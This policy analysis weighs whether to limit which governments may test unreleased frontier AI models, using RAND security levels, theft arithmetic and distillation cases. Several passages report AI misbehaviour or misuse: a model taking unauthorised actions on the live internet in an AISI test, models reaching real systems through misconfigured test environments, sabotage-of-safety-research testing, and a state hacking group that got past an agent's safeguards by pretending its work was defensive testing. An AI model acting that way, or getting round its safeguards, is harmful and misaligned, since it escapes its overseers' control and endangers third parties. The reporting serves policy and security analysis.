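# Security and nonproliferation arguments for restricting government access to unreleased frontier AI models

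## Background: unreleased models and the governments that test them

Only a few governments test the most capable AI models before the public can use them. One argument for keeping the number small is that each additional government with access adds a chance that someone steals the model, spies on its developer or spreads a dangerous ability. This security argument borrows from nonproliferation policy, which limits how many actors hold a dangerous capability and is best known from nuclear weapons.

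A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. Its developer most needs to protect the weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's help or permission. Developers of closed-weight models therefore keep the weights on their own servers, where customers send requests and get answers. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download.

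An unreleased model is one that its developer has not made generally available, whether or not it plans to. The line between released and unreleased is not always clear. Anthropic offers the same model as Claude Fable 5.1, for general use, and as Claude Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards in fields such as biology and cybersecurity and is available only to vetted people and organisations. Safeguards are the training and filters that stop a model from helping with dangerous requests. A government can therefore pay for the public version and still lack access to the one it would learn the most from.

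Pre-deployment testing evaluates a model's capabilities and safeguards before release. Developers do much of this testing themselves, and the dispute is over which governments should also be allowed to do it.

### Why a government wants to look early

The most obvious reason for governments to test unreleased models is to get early warning of what they can do. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, estimates the length of the hacking tasks a model can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need, and tracks how fast that length grows. According to The Decoder, AISI estimated in November 2025 that it was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 AISI had cut the doubling time to 4.7 months, and two new models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then exceeded even that trend. The revision raised the implied growth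 over a year from just under threefold to nearly sixfold, so a ministry that planned its cyber defences around the older estimate would be badly underprepared if the faster rate held. These measures are rough, and the jump may have been a one-off. AISI tested Mythos Preview before deployment, so British officials knew at least some of this before the model was deployed.

In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that invites developers to give the US government access to frontier models up to 30 days before wider release. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the stated purpose is to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, and an earlier draft had asked for 90 days. Besides studying a model, officials could use it to find and fix flaws in their own systems before attackers have an equally good tool. Britain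 has tried something similar. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reported that two pilot projects there had used frontier AI to find more than 1,000 possible weak spots.

A developer may have reason to play down a model's dangers in order to release it, or to exaggerate them for attention. Anthropic suggested that Mythos was too dangerous for public release, and the AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests. Quinn's *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?* describes a mixed result. AISI found a significant "step up" over earlier models, with strong performance on isolated tasks and weaker performance on long, realistic chains of attack, but it could not determine whether the model was a threat to well-defended systems. AISI later received a newer checkpoint (a saved version of the model), which became the first to complete both of its simulated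 cyberattack exercises. An outside test can therefore correct a developer's claim, but the correction may not hold for the next checkpoint, which is a reason to want continuing access rather than a single test.

Early access to a model does not give a government a veto over its release. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026) reports that officials were not blocking releases when the US widened its testing programme in May 2026, although their reviews could affect how and when a model came out.

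### Which governments have early access

Two governments have standing arrangements that are publicly known: the United States and the United Kingdom. Both rely on developers' consent.

The American arrangement began in August 2024, when the US AI Safety Institute, a new office inside the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), signed memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive each company's major new models before and after release, and it planned to suggest safety improvements to the companies, working closely with its British counterpart. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, describes the memoranda as non-binding.

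In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and put more emphasis on the commercial potential of AI, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025). Testing continued, and on 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and disclosed that it had renegotiated its older partnerships. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. A spokesperson confirmed that the OpenAI and Anthropic partnerships were "ongoing", according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, which brought the total to five developers.

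The US position has been less clear since the summer. The White House finished its voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities by August, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, but had still not published the text on 10 September, when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared. CAISI has been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its job is to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. In November it had no permanent head, had stopped publishing its research and was reporting informally to a White House office, according to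 ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). It is allocated $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. The US government still has agreements to see the leading American models early, but outsiders learn much less than before about its test results.

Britain's AI Security Institute, set up in 2023, is a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has more than 100 technical staff and advertises "priority access to top models" to potential recruits. It has a research memorandum with Google DeepMind and a continuing collaboration with Anthropic. It also studies risks other than hacking. In one set of tests, it took pre-release snapshots of two Anthropic models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, and simulated the work they might do inside an AI company to see whether they would sabotage safety research.

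AISI's access depends on developers, who decide model by model, and on the US government. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 without first giving it to AISI for testing, while OpenAI had let AISI test GPT-6 Astra only the week before, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. That same month, the US government asked developers to hold new models back from AISI, then dropped the request in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told reporters he was "very confident" that testing of the latest models would continue. Asked whether the deal would last, he said that a country reliant on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to Stan.

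Other governments generally meet a new American model when the public does, unless an ally with access tells them something sooner.

### A ladder of access

"Access" can mean anything from receiving a memo about a model to having a copy of it. It can be divided into five levels, starting with the most limited.

1. A written briefing. The developer describes the model and reports its own test results. Officials learn that something is coming, roughly what it can do and when to expect it. They cannot check any of this, and they learn nothing about dangers the developer did not think to test for.

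2. Hosted access with safeguards on. The model stays on the developer's servers, and government testers send it requests as a customer would, only earlier. They can measure its everyday abilities and try to trick it past its safeguards. But they cannot tell inability from refusal. If the safeguards block a question about a pathogen, the testers have no idea how good the answer would have been.

3. Hosted access with safeguards reduced. The connection is the same, but the developer has loosened or removed the safeguards. Now testers can measure the underlying ability, which is roughly what a thief would get, or a user who found a way round the filters. Developers "frequently" supply CAISI with models in this state, according to NIST. The cost is that testers may end up holding dangerous answers.

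4. Fine-tuning or inspection of internals, on the developer's servers. Fine-tuning is further training on examples that the testers choose. It can show whether a little extra training strips the safeguards away, or brings out abilities that ordinary questions missed. Inspection means examining the calculations inside the model as it produces an answer, which may help testers judge whether it behaves differently when it is under test. The weights stay put, but testers see more of how the developer built the model, and competitors would pay for that. NIST's announcement of the 2026 agreements mentions neither practice.

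5. Weight transfer. The government gets its own copy. It can run every test on the lower rungs for as long as it likes, on a secret network, and the developer never sees the questions. For some agencies that privacy matters a great deal, because a list of detailed questions about a nerve agent gives away what the agency already knows. The developer, for its part, has no reliable way to get the copy back.

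Real arrangements do not always fit a single level of access. The American agreements of May 2026 support testing in classified environments, but NIST does not explain where the weights are during testing. A developer could install the model in a secure government facility and have its own staff run it. Even if no official ever held that copy, it would have left the developer's usual servers, so the risk of theft would be closer to that of weight transfer than to that of ordinary hosting.

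### The argument for restriction

People who would keep a government out tend to stress different dangers, but their reasoning has a common form:

1. Giving a government access to an unreleased model creates a security risk.
2. That risk grows with the number of governments admitted, or with the admission of certain kinds of government.
3. The risk outweighs what access would gain.
4. No measure milder than refusal would contain the risk.

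Therefore developers, or the states with power over them, should refuse.

The four premises need a separate hearing on each rung, because their plausibility changes a lot from one to the next.

Every level of access creates some risk, if only because a briefing can leak. Leaked weights are more serious than a leaked briefing because they give away the model permanently. With hosted access, testers never hold the weights, so the concerns are instead what testers or a spy could learn from the model's answers, and distillation, which means training another model on those answers so that it picks up some of the first model's abilities.

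The second premise combines two claims that lead to different policies. One is that the number of governments is the problem. In that case each addition makes things worse, whichever government it is, so the objection applies to Britain as well as to any newcomer, and the natural remedy is a cap. The other claim is that certain kinds of government are the problem. The remedy is then vetting, and objectors need evidence about the particular government, such as a record of poor security or close ties to a rival power. The number of governments is also a crude measure of exposure. Evaluators from across the US government may take part in CAISI's tests, so one large state could easily expose a model to more people than several small ones would.

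The risks and benefits of testing are hard to weigh because they tend to rise together. Testers learn most from the levels of access at which a leak would do the most damage. The benefit also depends on what other testers share. An outside government needs its own tests more now than it did when CAISI was publishing results. Some of the benefit also goes to countries that don't do the testing, because when AISI finds a weakness and the developer fixes it, the fix helps everyone, including countries with no early access.

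The last premise is probably the hardest to establish. Government access can take several forms, from a copy of the weights to hosted access to a written briefing, each milder than the one before. Showing that handing over weights is reckless gives a good reason to offer hosted access instead, but no reason yet to refuse access altogether. An argument for shutting a government out completely has to hold even for a written briefing, which carries the least risk. Likewise, the fact that a briefing does little harm doesn't justify handing over the weights.

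## Does wider government access make theft and espionage more likely?

People who worry about wider access often speak of "leaks" as if there were only one kind. There are at least three. A thief can steal the weights from a government that holds a copy. A testing government, or someone on its staff, can use its access to spy on the developer. And anyone who can send a model questions can use distillation to copy some of its abilities. Each kind of leak depends on the level of access:

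| Level of access | Theft of weights from the government | Spying by testers | Copying through queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written briefing | No copy to steal | Slight: launch dates, rough abilities | Impossible |
| Hosted, safeguards on | No copy to steal | Some: an early look at the product and at ways past its safeguards | Possible |
| Hosted, safeguards reduced | No copy to steal | Some, as above | Possible, including answers that the public never gets |
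| Fine-tuning or inspection | No copy to steal | Serious: clues to design and training | Possible |
| Weight transfer | Possible | Serious | Possible, without limit and out of the developer's sight |

Stolen weights are the most frightening item on the list, and four of the five levels of access don't hand any over.

A hosted tester still has a login, however, and an attacker who stole it could gain initial access to the developer's systems. Fine-tuning and inspection require more complex connections to the servers that hold the weights, so they probably give an attacker more ways in. In each case, the attacker would still have to steal the weights from the developer, which can monitor the connection or cut it off.

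### How thieves get at weights

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research institute RAND, describes how someone might steal a frontier model and what it would take to stop them. RAND's researchers interviewed about 30 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. Some of the technical detail is out of date, but people still use RAND's scale to grade AI companies' security.

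The researchers collected 38 methods of attack. Some are familiar, such as exploiting outdated software or tricking an employee into revealing a password. A USB cable that costs $180 can give an attacker full remote control of a device. Other methods, such as bribery, extortion, getting an accomplice hired and armed break-in, have little to do with computers. Attackers had already used the vast majority of the 38 methods somewhere. A defence against one method often does nothing to stop another, so a company with excellent software security can still lose its weights if an employee takes a bribe.

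RAND then sorted attackers into five classes by their resources, and defined five security levels to match:

1. Level 1 stops amateurs, including people who attack everything at random and hope.
2. Level 2 stops most professional hackers who are looking for an easy target.
3. Level 3 stops criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees.
4. Level 4 stops most standard operations by leading state hacking groups, the kind that a top cyber power can mount more than 100 times a year.
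5. Level 5 could plausibly stop most of the handful of operations to which such a power gives top priority.

Level 5 is extremely demanding. Except when the model is in production use, the weights sit on a network with no connection to the outside world, behind eight independent layers of security. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve this, and that anyone who tried would probably need help from the national security community. (A government with strong cyber agencies can therefore make a developer safer as well as less safe, which the argument for restriction tends to leave out.)

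The experts largely agreed about the lowest two levels and disagreed about the top two. Some thought level 3 would be enough against anybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a top state. Levels 4 and 5 are therefore best read as educated guesses.

RAND's analysis strengthens the case for restricting weight transfers to governments. One of the 38 attack methods it lists is to find an additional, less secure copy, and RAND warns that such a copy can undo otherwise comprehensive security. Even at security level 2, it asks developers to keep every copy on a small number of monitored systems. Some of its experts would limit authorised access to the weights to a few dozen people at most, though others called such a cut unnecessary or impractical. A government that runs its own copy needs its own machines and administrators, which the developer does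 not supervise.

Early leaks fit this worry. By 2024, RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The models were Meta's LLaMA, in 2023, and one from the French company Mistral, in early 2024. Neither leak seems to have involved a hacker. Meta had sent LLaMA to approved researchers, and someone posted it online about a week later. Mistral blamed an employee of a customer with early access. No government was involved in either case, but weight transfer would create the same risk, because the developer would again be giving a copy to an outsider it trusts.

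### How well developers guard their own copies

How much risk an extra copy of a model adds depends on how well the original is protected, and the original isn't very well protected. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. Two people familiar with the matter put both companies at or just below level 3, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). At that level a company can keep out criminals but can't reliably keep out a capable state. Brianna Rosen, who used to work on the National Security Council and has examined both companies' security, said level 3 was "well below what you need" against China.

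Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. The objection is fair, since outsiders can miss controls that a company doesn't disclose. But Anthropic had already conceded most of RAND's point in its August risk report, which put two kinds of attacker "out of scope" for its current safeguards: sophisticated insiders, and states that use chains of previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic added that no frontier developer could stop them. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap lists preventing the theft of its models among the areas where the company must "quickly and dramatically" improve. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an analysis of how companies protect their internal models, also puts frontier developers at roughly level 3.

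Experts interviewed by RAND generally agreed that people inside an organisation are also a significant source of risk. In 2024 US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with copying more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres to a personal account. The files contained trade secrets rather than model weights, but the case shows how much a single employee might take even when no foreign government has been given access.

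Contractors and partners are another weak point. In April 2026 an unauthorised group of users reached Claude Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's most closely restricted model, through access the company had given a contractor. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, they did this on the day Anthropic opened the model to a limited set of partners. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes contractors at data-labelling companies who got a key to Mythos Preview and used it without permission. They took no weights, and this may be the same incident.

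Restrictionists can fairly cite this incident as proof that outside accounts leak. If a contractor's key can reach the wrong people on launch day, so can a ministry's. But the incident is also some of the best available evidence for hosted access. The access control failed, but the weights stayed where they were, and Anthropic could cut off access by cancelling the key. It could not have done that if the contractor had held a copy of the model.

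### The arithmetic of extra copies

Suppose that several organisations hold the weights, and that thieves succeed or fail against each one independently. Call the chance that they rob the developer p0, and the chances for each of n governments p1 to pn. All the holders keep their copies safe only if each one does, so you multiply together the chances of safety and subtract the result from 1:

chance of at least one theft = 1 − (1 − p0)(1 − p1)…(1 − pn)

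Nobody knows the real probabilities. The ones here are illustrative, and cover some fixed period such as a year.

| Chance of theft from the developer | Governments that hold the weights | Chance of at least one theft |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | 5% |
| 5% | Ten, at 1% each | 14% |
| 50% | None | 50% |
| 50% | Ten, at 1% each | 55% |
| 1% | None | 1% |
| 1% | Ten, at 1% each | 10% |
| 5% | Nine at 1%, one at 20% | 31% |
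| 5% | Ten, at 5% each | 43% |

If the developer is fairly secure, giving ten careful governments access nearly triples the risk of theft, from 5% to 14%. If the developer already has a 50% chance of losing its weights, giving the same governments access adds about five percentage points. Given what the 2026 reviews found, the second case may be more realistic, at least if a top state makes stealing the weights a priority.

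That is only partly reassuring, because the extra five points are the cases in which the developer keeps its copy safe and a government loses one. A 5% chance of losing a dangerous model is not small. If developers reach level 4 or 5 and cut their own risk to 1%, the same ten governments would raise the total tenfold. The argument against giving governments the weights therefore gets stronger as developers improve their security, and someone who dismisses it today because OpenAI and Anthropic are at level 3 should expect to change their mind later.

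In the table, one careless government, at 20%, adds more to the total risk than nine careful ones. Removing it lowers the total from 31% to 13%, while removing the nine careful governments lowers it only to 24%. On these numbers, vetting governments reduces risk more than capping how many have access. But a cap may make sense if nobody can identify the careless government in advance, or if most governments protect the model no better than the developer does. Ten governments at 5% each would bring the total to 43%.

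Real holders' risks are not independent, because governments buy much of the same software and the same few states would be trying to steal from them. If the ten 1% risks all came from one shared flaw, so that thieves could rob either all ten or none, the total risk would be about 6% instead of 14%. As long as the individual risks stay the same, this sort of correlation makes "at least one theft" less likely, because thefts tend to happen together. The independent figure of 14% is already close to the maximum of 15%, which is the sum of the individual risks.

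The individual chances probably wouldn't stay the same, though. A ministry that no serious hacker bothers with today would become a target on the day it received frontier weights. An attacker who failed against the developer would move on to whichever holder looked weakest. Estimates based on how often a government has suffered break-ins in the past will therefore be too low, possibly by a lot. (RAND makes a related point about its own estimates of how feasible each attack is. They apply to a single operation, and a determined state can try many times.)

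Hosted access adds no new terms to the formula because it creates no new holders of the weights. At most, it raises p0 slightly, through stolen logins and extra connections. If each of ten hosted governments added a tenth of a percentage point, the developer's risk would rise from 5% to 6%. The tenth of a point is made up, like the other figures, but hosted access would approach the risk from ten extra copies only if each government's login were nearly as dangerous as a full copy of the weights held by that government.

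### Governments as custodians

The arguments so far all depend on how well governments keep secrets. Rich Western allies do not have a good record of this, although proposals to restrict access often assume they are much better at it than some other governments.

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began to publish hacking tools from the US National Security Agency (NSA). Nobody has publicly established how the group got them. In April 2017 it released EternalBlue, a tool that exploited a flaw in Windows. Microsoft had issued a fix a month earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. In May, attackers used EternalBlue to spread WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded payment. According to RAND, it infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries. In June, NotPetya, which also used EternalBlue, destroyed data and cost its victims more than $10 billion.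 The US and British governments blamed North Korea for WannaCry and the Russian military for NotPetya. If they were right, two hostile states had used an NSA tool within three months of its release.

The CIA also suffered a serious breach in the same period. In March 2017 WikiLeaks published a large collection of the agency's hacking tools, and a jury later convicted a former CIA programmer, Joshua Schulte, over the leak. Both agencies had money, vetted staff and classified networks. American intelligence agencies come first in RAND's list of organisations that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security. The full record is probably worse than the public one, since many of the national security experts RAND spoke to said the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never been made public.

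On 4 August 2026 AISI reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken several unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests. The model was running without its cyber safeguards and had internet access by design, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Nobody stole anything, so this wasn't a failure of custody in the NSA's sense, but AISI lost control of a test even though it is probably the most experienced government tester in the world. Private testing has gone wrong too. A few days before AISI's report, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models got into real computer systems because an outside evaluator's test environment was misconfigured.

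Hacking tools are an imperfect stand-in for model weights. EternalBlue would fit on any memory stick, while a frontier model takes up terabytes, and RAND expects the size to make copying easier to notice and block. But no fix can make a stolen model stop working, whereas Microsoft could fix the Windows flaw that EternalBlue exploited, which protected everyone who installed the fix from that tool.

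Defenders of restriction can reasonably reply that if two well-funded agencies, the NSA and the CIA, can't keep their most dangerous tools secret, fewer organizations should hold such tools, and that those failures are a poor reason to trust twenty more. They can add that the NSA had advantages most governments lack, so a typical ministry would presumably do worse at protecting something the same attackers wanted.

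This reply seems right about weight transfer, but it is a case against extra copies for anyone, including allies. It implies that American and British officials should also test models on the developer's servers unless there is a strong reason for them to have their own copy. It also doesn't show that any particular newcomer is careless. A state that never held tools like the NSA's never had the chance to lose them, so its clean record is weak evidence that it is careful. The NSA's bad record is also weak evidence against that state. It would be better to inspect the facility where the government wants to keep the weights and grade it on a scale like RAND's. Rich or poor governments could fail such an inspection, and a developer at level 3 could hardly demand level 5 from anyone else.

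### What testers could learn

Spying by the testers themselves doesn't require the weights to go anywhere, so it is a more serious objection to hosted access. An official who tests an unreleased model learns what a company is about to sell. If the official's government backs a national AI champion, that knowledge has an obvious buyer. The official might also be working for a third country. (Arms inspectors have raised the same suspicion for decades.)

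How much a spy could learn depends on what the developer shows the government. A briefing contains mostly dates and claims. Testers with hosted access discover the model's strengths and, more usefully for an attacker, ways to bypass its safeguards that the developer hasn't yet blocked. A list of these bypasses would be worth stealing from a testing institute even if the institute held no weights.

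Fine-tuning and inspection could also expose a model's architecture, the basic plan of its structure. RAND notes that the architecture contains much less information than the weights, little enough to leave "in the mind of an engineer". A tester who can examine the model's internal calculations might work out parts of that plan, which rivals could use in their own models.

Developers have already shown governments more than the ladder of access would suggest. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI and Anthropic gave researchers at CAISI and AISI access to their models, training data and classifiers (the filters that screen dangerous requests and answers). The aim was to test how well the models stood up to attack, and examining a filter's design is a good way to find holes in it. A competitor's spy would want the same information. The two companies evidently thought the exchange worthwhile with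 these two governments, but they might reasonably refuse it to a government they knew less well and still offer that government ordinary hosted access.

Much of what a hosted tester learns soon loses its value, which reduces the danger of espionage. A government that sees a model 30 days early has a 30-day lead over paying customers, and after the launch a rival can study the product for itself. This doesn't hold for models that the developer never releases, or for versions with fewer safeguards. The worry about espionage is therefore strongest for the models that governments most want to test.

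The other is that developers already give many outsiders access. The Next Web reported that for eleven months, until April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons failed to run on about 133 million conversations between its contractors and its models. Spies also don't need to be given access. In 2023, a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*. A team of a dozen government testers, whose names the developer knows and whose every query it can log, adds little to this existing exposure.

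A developer has fewer remedies against a foreign official who leaks its secrets than against a contractor who does. It can fire a contractor, sue them and ask the police to help. If an official passes secrets to their own country's industry, that country's police may not be interested. The developer's main remedy would be to end the government's access, which would not recover the secrets.

### Copying a model by asking it questions

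Distillation is an ordinary technique that developers use to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. To copy someone else's model, you send it a huge number of questions, collect the answers and train your own model to give similar ones. You can also have the stronger model grade your model's work, or ask it to write out its reasoning and train on that. Keeping the weights on the developer's servers doesn't prevent this, because distillation requires only the model's outputs.

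The best-documented cases come from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which reports that three Chinese AI companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for about 150,000. The companies mostly tried to copy Claude's abilities in coding, reasoning and tool use. Anthropic did not sell access in China, so they went through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and hid the copying among ordinary customers' requests.

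Other evidence supports the same conclusion. OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had found ways round its access restrictions to collect answers, according to Just Security. A White House memo in April 2026 described campaigns by foreign companies to extract abilities from American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On 8 September three US agencies, including the NSA and the FBI, named six Chinese companies that had extracted billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) over millions of interactions since at least late 2024, according to MeriTalk. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew about this, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

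China's embassy called the White House's accusation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*. The accusers have interests of their own, and Anthropic used its findings to argue for limits on chip exports to China. It also counted the exchanges without measuring how much they improved anyone's model. Still, it traced some of the accounts to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched the timing of MiniMax's activity to the company's public product plans. It seems very likely that the copying happened, but its effect is much less clear.

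None of these campaigns needed a government's access to a model. The companies copied models that were already on sale, through accounts that anyone could open with a false name and a payment card. Refusing to let Kenya or Brazil, for example, test a model before its launch would not have stopped any of them.

Unlike a released model, an unreleased one has no accounts for sale, so a government tester would be one of very few people able to copy it. Early access is evidently valuable. When Anthropic released a new model in the middle of MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. A few weeks' early access might let a dishonest tester's associates release a rival product sooner. The objection is strong if the developer never puts the model on general sale, because the tester's access might then be the only practical way to copy it.

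The risk of theft depends on what testers can see as well as how often they can query the model. Developers often hide the reasoning a model writes before it answers, partly because it is such good material for training other models. In October 2026 the security company Xint described a flaw in OpenAI's systems that let its researchers move this hidden reasoning from one model to another. Townsend (2026), in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals*, says the flaw could have made copying cheaper. Testers looking for signs of deception or sabotage have good reason to want the same reasoning, so hiding it from them protects against copying but makes their tests worse.

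High-volume querying is easier to guard against. RAND's measures for security level 3, which the leading developers are thought to have nearly reached, include limiting how many queries one set of credentials can make. Someone copying a model through its answers needs to ask enormous numbers of similar questions, aimed at the abilities their own model lacks. Anthropic says it recognized such copying by variations on a single prompt, which arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts. A testing institute has one account under its own name, and would have to explain large numbers of requests unrelated to its evaluation, such as Python questions during a biosecurity test.

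## Does wider government access spread dangerous capabilities?

A government could do harm with a model even if the weights never left the developer's servers. Its testers could use their account to look for ways to break into other countries' computers, work on a weapon or improve domestic surveillance, and they could pass what they found to an ally or a militia. This objection therefore applies to hosted access as well as to weight transfer, but it has little force against a written briefing, which lets nobody use the model.

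### Misuse by the government that tests

States already misuse hosted models. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a hacking group that it linked, with high confidence, to the Chinese state. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), the group told Anthropic's coding agent (a model that carries out long tasks by itself) that the work was defensive security testing, then left an estimated 80 to 90% of the hands-on work to it. The agent targeted about 30 organisations and got into a few of them, but it made up some of its results, so the hackers had to check its work. OpenAI and Microsoft had earlier disrupted several state-linked groups that were using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 for cyber operations, according to *Geopolitical Considerations*, published in 2024 by NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency.

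These hackers, like the companies behind the distillation campaigns, used products already on sale, so keeping their governments out of testing would not have stopped them. A hostile tester would have a more capable model, perhaps with its safeguards off. But it would be using a named account on a server that the developer monitors, and Anthropic caught the Chinese group through that sort of monitoring.

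Monitoring works less well here than against distillation. A request to find flaws in a popular browser looks the same whether the tester means to report the flaws or keep them secret. In *Cut Off*, an essay on access to frontier AI, Leicht points out that the NSA would have good reason to learn which flaws a new model can find, so that it could use them before anyone installs a fix. Every government with a hacking agency has the same incentive, so the objection applies to current testers as much as to new ones.

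Developers can reduce the temptation by choosing tests that show how capable a model is without giving testers a new way into anybody's systems. ExploitBench, a set of tasks from Carnegie Mellon University, has a model build attacks on 41 publicly known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. AISI's cyber ranges are simulated networks. Attacks on old flaws still work against people who haven't updated their software, and a developer can restrict testers to such exercises only while it hosts the model.

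The value of early access differs for other kinds of misuse. Answers that help with a biological weapon stay useful once someone has written them down, and no software update can undo them, so even brief access to a model with reduced safeguards could matter. Early access would help much less with repression. A security service that wants a model to read intercepted messages needs it to process huge volumes for years, so a released model would be more useful than a few weeks on a testing account. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists both surveillance and biological misuse among the activities the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

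### What the restricted models could do

Hacking is the best-documented danger. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found critical flaws in every major operating system and browser on its own. In *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, Shah (2026) reports that a newer version completed both of AISI's ranges in May 2026. It succeeded in six of ten attempts at "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a company network that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, and in three of ten at "Cooling Tower".

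In joint tests published in July by UK AISI / CAISI (2026), the most capable closed models achieved "arbitrary code execution", which lets an attacker run any code they choose on the target, for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws in ExploitBench. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the public versions would have done less. The simulated network was also easier to attack than a real one in some ways, because nobody was defending it and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms.

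Such attempts are also cheap. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre estimated in March 2026 that a full attempt at a simulated attack on a business cost about £65, Woodward and Rogoyski report. A government with bad intentions would therefore benefit from early access to the best model. But it would probably get a similar model later anyway, so the value of excluding it depends on how long that would take.

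### What a restriction buys

A restriction on access buys delay. The delay ends when the developer releases the model, when the excluded government can use an equally capable model from a rival, or when someone publishes an equally capable open-weight model, whichever happens soonest:

delay = the shortest of (time to public release, time to an equal rival model, time to an equal open-weight model)

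Suppose a model is due for release in six weeks, and an open-weight model will match it in six months. Keeping a government out of testing then delays that government's access to the model's capabilities by six weeks. If the developer never releases the model, the same decision delays access by up to six months. These timings are illustrative.

| Case | Public release | Equal rival model | Equal open-weight model | Delay |
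|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary launch | 6 weeks | 4 months | 6 months | 6 weeks |
| Never released, no rival | Never | None | 6 months | 6 months |
| Never released, rival catches up | Never | 3 months | 6 months | 3 months |
| Released only with safeguards, which the tester would have had removed | 6 weeks, with safeguards | 4 months, with safeguards | 6 months | Up to 6 months |

The last row matters because a public launch doesn't give everyone the unrestricted version that the testers had. If the safeguards hold, an excluded government has to wait for that version until it can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model of the same quality. If the safeguards are easy to get round, the delay shrinks towards six weeks. The case for exclusion is therefore weakest for ordinary hosted testing just before a launch, and stronger for access with reduced safeguards.

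Rivals caught up with Mythos Preview fairly quickly, at least on one test, "The Last Ones". By 23 July, about ten weeks after AISI's May results, four publicly released closed models had also completed it. Kimi K3, whose Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, was about to publish the weights, had completed it too. However, Kimi K3 succeeded in only one of ten attempts, and it achieved arbitrary code execution on none of the 41 ExploitBench flaws.

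A six-week head start can also matter more than its length suggests, because a tester who finds a flaw in the first week can keep using it until someone else finds and fixes it, perhaps for years. The calculation gives only the length of the head start, and the damage depends on what a government would do with it. A state that wants to attack at once gains more from six weeks than one that is slowly building up its cyber forces.

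An honest government that is denied early access loses the same six weeks, which it might have used to prepare. Once the model launches, criminals can try it on the same day as the government's defenders.

### How far behind open-weight models are

A reasonable current estimate is that open-weight models trail the best closed models by six months in hacking. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, Epoch AI, October 2026) found that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. AISI found the shorter lag on narrow hacking tasks and the longer one on its ranges, where a model must sustain a long attack by itself.

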